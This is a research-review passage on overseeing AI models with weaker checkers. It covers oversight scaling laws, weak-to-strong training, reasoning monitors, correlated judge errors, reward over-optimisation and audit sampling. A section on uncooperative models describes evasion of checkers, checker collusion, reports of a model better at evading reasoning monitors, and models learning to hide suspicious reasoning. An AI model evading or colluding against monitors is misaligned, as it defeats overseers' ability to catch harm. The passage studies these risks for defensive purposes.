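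A more capable model isn't always a much better checker. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Checkers also rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, partly because they worked out their own answers and got them wrong. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

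An operator can sometimes narrow the gap by using a weaker large model instead of a stronger checker. On one group of fairly easy problems, filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Newer judges also have trouble with long tasks. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could find faults planted in the work of AI research agents. The best judge overall, GPT-5.3-codex, found 54.5% of the tool-use faults and 47.5% of the faults in the final reports. Smaller open-weight judges did poorly in most settings.

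Slightly older models can usefully compare newer ones. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the strongest models from an earlier half-year compared newer models' answers, and the choice of judge among the top three made little difference. That study predicted each model's overall performance, where mistakes on individual answers can cancel out, whereas a checker has to judge each answer correctly.

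### A rating system for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo ratings, which come from chess, to estimate how quickly oversight fails. In their games, an overseer with rating G tries to expose or stop an opponent with rating H. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings this is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it is 9%.

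Each model gets one game rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model below some minimum ability g₁ can't really play, so its game rating is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line:

game rating = R₁ + α × (general rating − g₁)

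Here R₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, and α is the number of game points gained per point of general ability. Above g₂ the rating is flat again, because extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. A checker that looks for telephone numbers is probably on this upper plateau, where a weak model does as well as a strong one. Between the plateaus, a given gap in general ability puts the overseer further behind in game points if α is large. If both players' ratings followed the same line with α = 0.5, an overseer 400 general points behind would be 200 game points behind and win 24% of the time.

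The researchers also calculated whether it helps to cross the gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose α is 1 for both sides and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when their general ability is equal. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall success rate falls to 52%. In a game that favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

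The next table gives the estimates for the four games at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
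| Wargame | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates for all four games generally fall as the gap widens. Which side gains more from greater ability depends on the game. In debate, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters. In the code game, the opponents' ratings rose faster than the reviewers', mainly because stronger models more often managed to write a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

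These figures come from models playing roles in simple games, so they are not failure rates for real checkers. The researchers measured only single steps, and the results for several steps are calculations that assume the straight lines continue. None of the games tests a plain content rule.

### Several weak checkers together

If one weak checker isn't reliable enough, an operator can combine several. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and the checkers had to pick a correct one. The generation-verification gap is

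share of questions with at least one correct answer − share where the checkers pick a correct one

The first term is what a perfect checker would achieve.

| How the answer is chosen | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no checker | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Highest score from the top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points |
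| Weaver, a weighted combination | 87.7% | 4.2 points |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% | 0 |

Reward models are models trained to score answers. Simply averaging ten of them was worse than using the top-ranked one, because the bad scores diluted the good ones. Weaver instead turns each score into a vote and gives reliable checkers more weight. Suppose checker A approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while checker B approves 60% and 50%. If A approves an answer and B rejects it, a simple vote is tied. But if half of all answers are correct, the odds that this one is correct are

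(0.9 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 2.4

That is a probability of 71%. Weaver estimates each checker's reliability mostly from how often the checkers agree, and needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. The calculation treats the checkers' errors as independent, so checkers that share mistakes can look more reliable than they are.

Weaver's 33 checkers had up to 72 billion parameters, so "weak" here means imperfect rather than small. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and no checker was larger than that, Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer.

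The researchers then trained a single checker with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with 99.97% less computation for checking, although the model that wrote the answers was about 175 times its size. But it was trained on the large checkers' scores on the same benchmark it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it could judge unfamiliar problems. Choosing among 100 answers is also easier than judging a single answer as it is generated, because a correct answer only has to score higher than the others.

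### Training a strong checker with a weak one

A weak model can also serve as a teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by much weaker ones. The experiment stood in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong student would reach 90% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the teacher's. The student has then recovered half the gap:

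(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confident predictions that contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to a checker's, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

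Later work found similar limits. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the recovered share fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration. It also reports that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

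Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. On judging chat answers, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days, and the Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on judging mathematics and 47% on judging code. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

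Even if the training works, the operator ends up with a strong checker, which is harder to trust than a weak one.

### Reading the reasoning as it is written

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a checker more to read. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that looks for nine types of error in this reasoning:

- In understanding the question: misreading it, leaving out a condition, or translating it wrongly into symbols.
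- In working it out: invalid logic, wrong calculations, or contradictions.
- In managing the process: going round in circles, drifting off the subject, or concluding too early.

The monitor is an ordinary language model with written instructions. After each step, it reads the question and all the reasoning so far. If it finds an error, it names the type, quotes the passage and stops the large model. The test had 450 flawed pieces of reasoning, 50 for each error type, and the monitor had to identify the first bad step. The researchers measured false alarms on 193 correct solutions.

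| Checker | First bad step found | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to look for factual errors | 36.2% | 84.5% |
| Reward model for mathematical steps, 7 billion parameters | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the list of error types | 63.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the list | 87.1% | 1.0% |

The list raised Gemini's score by 24 points, and almost all of that came from the third group of errors. Detection of circular reasoning rose from 2% to 94%, while detection of wrong calculations stayed at 92%. Even with the list, detection of omitted conditions was only 42%. Naming an error helps much more when the error is visible in the text than when something is missing from it.

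Errors in managing the process were rare in ordinary mathematics solutions, and most of the examples came from reasoning that someone had deliberately disrupted. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 83% on the other six types. The test also provides little evidence about weak monitors, because Gemini is more capable than many of the models whose reasoning it read. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b did nearly as well, at 83.6%, but GPT-4o scored only 68.7% with the same instructions.

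The monitor treats a blank line as the end of a step. In one case, a model repeated itself without blank lines, so the monitor read the whole loop as a single step, and the run took 50 seconds instead of 42. Calling a language model after every step also takes a lot of computation.

### Predicting a harmful answer from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied a content rule. They gave reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from each model's reasoning whether it would refuse. The reasoning text can mislead a reader. In one example, a model writes that it shouldn't explain how to smuggle drugs, then explains it anyway.

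The probe reduces the model's activations to 50 numbers and computes their weighted sum. The table compares the probe's F1 score for identifying safe answers with those of two checkers that read the text. The scores for guessing differ because some models refused more often than others.

| Model checked | Guessing | Probe | Best harmful-text classifier | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7 billion | 27.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
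| s1.1, 14 billion | 14.0 | 54.8 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | 44.8 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 51.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 22.7 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 25.9 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 37.7 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1, o4-mini and human readers. So a tiny checker with access to the activations can do better than a far more capable one that has only the text. But the probe's lead is less general than the table suggests. On a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, it was clearly ahead of the harmful-text classifiers only for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter s1.1 models, and it was behind them for R1-Distill-Llama.

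The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. For the smallest s1.1 model, its F1 score rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe needs about half the reasoning to be reliable. If the service hides the reasoning, waiting that long doesn't delay what the reader sees, because the answer hasn't started yet. But the models had received no further safety training after learning to reason, and the probe predicted only whether they would refuse, which doesn't require checking whether any step of the reasoning is correct.

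## Can the checker be relied on if the large model does not cooperate?

A checker's error rates on test sets may not hold for a large model that works against it, because that model's harmful answers may mostly be ones the checker gets wrong. A harmful answer can get through by evasion, in which the large model's output misleads the checker into giving it a low score, or by collusion, in which the checker recognises the output as harmful but passes it anyway.

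A checker's accuracy in tests doesn't show whether the large model can evade it or whether the checker will collude. Suppose a checker catches 95 of 100 harmful answers in a test. If every harmful answer in actual use resembles the five it missed, it will catch none of them. A colluding checker could catch all 100 in the test and still pass harmful output later, so the argument that a checker won't collude rests on its limited abilities.

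Researchers study these problems in control evaluations, which test oversight against a model that deliberately tries to undermine it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring in general as highly useful but imperfect and vulnerable to attack. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

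A checker can also miss a large model's errors without any deliberate evasion. The two models may have learned the same mistakes, or training may have shifted the large model's output towards cases the checker misses.

### When two checkers miss the same answers

An operator who doubts one checker can add a second and stop the answer if either raises an alarm. If each checker misses a share m of harmful answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

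m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The table applies this to two checkers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

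k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of this gap, even when the method had access to the correct labels. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on about one in 11 of those.

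People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall on this dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, in which ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

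### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may come from certain wrong options being more tempting than others, rather than from similar training.

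In the larger group of models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Models with neither in common still agreed often. Models from different companies can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An operator who wants independent checkers should therefore run them on the same harmful examples and count how many they both miss.

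More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two checkers that each catch 90% of harmful answers would agree on 82% of them by chance, with both catching 81% and both missing 1%. If they instead both miss 5.5%, they agree on 91%, and their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

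Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The models' errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. A more capable checker would narrow the gap in ability and understand more of what it reads, but its remaining mistakes may be more like the large model's.

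### Do checkers favour models like themselves?

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes affect a judge's verdicts. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. They measured the models' accuracy and similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

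All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. The bias was stronger in the small judges, the kind an operator would want to use as checkers. The experiment can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because researchers don't know how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

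Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the practical cost of such similarity. Their study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, and its main measure was

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a large model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker shares more of the large model's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

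The gains from checking were largest when the checker and the model it checked came from different families, and smallest when a model checked itself. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Shared mistakes may not fully explain the weak results of self-checking, since Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96% of their answers, which left less for a second check to find.

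Researchers have also asked whether judges prefer their own writing. A judge may give its own answers higher marks because they are better, not because it is biased, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's marks with separate reference judgments of quality. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids the problem by using only wrong answers to questions about medical images. Even with the source hidden, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

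Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result when they removed writing style. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. The judges didn't favor their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. They scored a selection higher when a label said it was their own, whether or not the label was true. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a model can be neutral about matters of taste and still repeat its own factual errors. Hiding the large model's name from the checker should remove the effect of labels, but it can't correct a mistake that both models have learned.

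### When the checker's score becomes a training target

Developers can make a checker less useful by training the large model to get better scores from it. Suppose the large model produces 100 harmful answers and the checker flags 90. The developers then train the model until it no longer produces answers of the flagged kind. Only 10 harmful answers remain, but the checker flags none of them, so the operator can't tell whether the harm has stopped. If training also makes answers of the missed kind more common, harm can rise again while the score stays perfect.

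The best-known experiments on this effect concern reward models trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels, producing imperfect copies of it. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for a copy's score and tracked the gold score. At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the gold score fell while the copy's score kept rising, which is known as over-optimisation.

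With reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring answers, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after training. α describes the early gains, and β determines how quickly they fade. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, and the improvement is gone by d = 7.4.

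Both coefficients depend on the reward model, and the 2022 study found that they change smoothly with its size. If a different reward model lowered β to 0.4, the peak would be 1.79 and come later, at d = 4.5. Small scorers may reach their peak sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which are easy to increase without improving an answer. The study also found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. The 2022 formula fitted these results well, but a simpler curve fitted them about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than the exact equation.

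These experiments measured general answer quality, not harm, and used models in place of human judges. They are relevant to safety checkers because any imperfect score, including a checker's, can improve without the thing it measures improving.

Selection can cause the same problem without any training. The 2022 study also found over-optimisation when the system generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score. A service does something similar if it responds to every alarm by asking the large model to try again. Suppose 99% of the model's answers to a request are harmful, and the checker misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 2% of harmless ones. If the service refuses after the first alarm, it shows a harmful answer 9.9% of the time. If it retries until an answer passes, that rises to about 91%.

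The direct remedy is to limit retries and keep the checker's scores out of training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that using monitors' outputs as a training signal could make the monitors less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that feedback on a model's written reasoning may teach the model to hide suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output.

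Keeping scores out of training means giving up the benefit of training on them, which in the first example removed 90 of the 100 harmful answers. Developers could train against one checker and reserve another for monitoring, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. If the second checker also misses 10% of harmful answers, and its misses are independent of the first's, it should catch nine of the ten that remain. If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, it would catch four or five.

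### What random human audits can rule out

People can check the checkers by reading a random sample of the answers that passed. The sample has to be random, because one chosen by the checker's scores would leave out the harmful answers that it confidently rates as safe. If a share r of the passed answers is harmful, the chance that n sampled answers are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the operator needs

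(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To rule out a harmful-answer rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers must read 2,995 answers and find all of them harmless. At two minutes each, this takes about 100 hours. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as long. If reviewers find one harmful answer, they need to read about 4,700 in total to support the 1 in 1,000 limit. If they find none but would recognise only 80% of harmful answers, they need about 3,750.

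A clean audit puts an upper bound on how often harmful answers get through, but it may reveal little about how well the checker works. If only 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful and the checker misses every one, a sample of 3,000 answers will contain no harmful ones 74% of the time. To measure the miss rate, the operator needs to test the checker on answers already known to be harmful. Catching 29 out of 29 rules out a miss rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, provided the test answers resemble the harmful answers in real use.

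Audits are also better at measuring harm than at preventing it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system whose checker accepted many errors of a particular kind, which left a lasting error rate of 25%. Auditing a random 40% of cases lowered this only to 22%, because most audits covered cases that the checker already judged well. Four checkers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but this required four checks per case, and real checkers are unlikely to be that independent.

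If an audit shows that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands are harmful, an agent that runs 10,000 commands a day could still run almost ten harmful ones daily. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a badly named file. If a single command could delete a customer database, a person should approve such commands before they run, even if the last audit found no problems.
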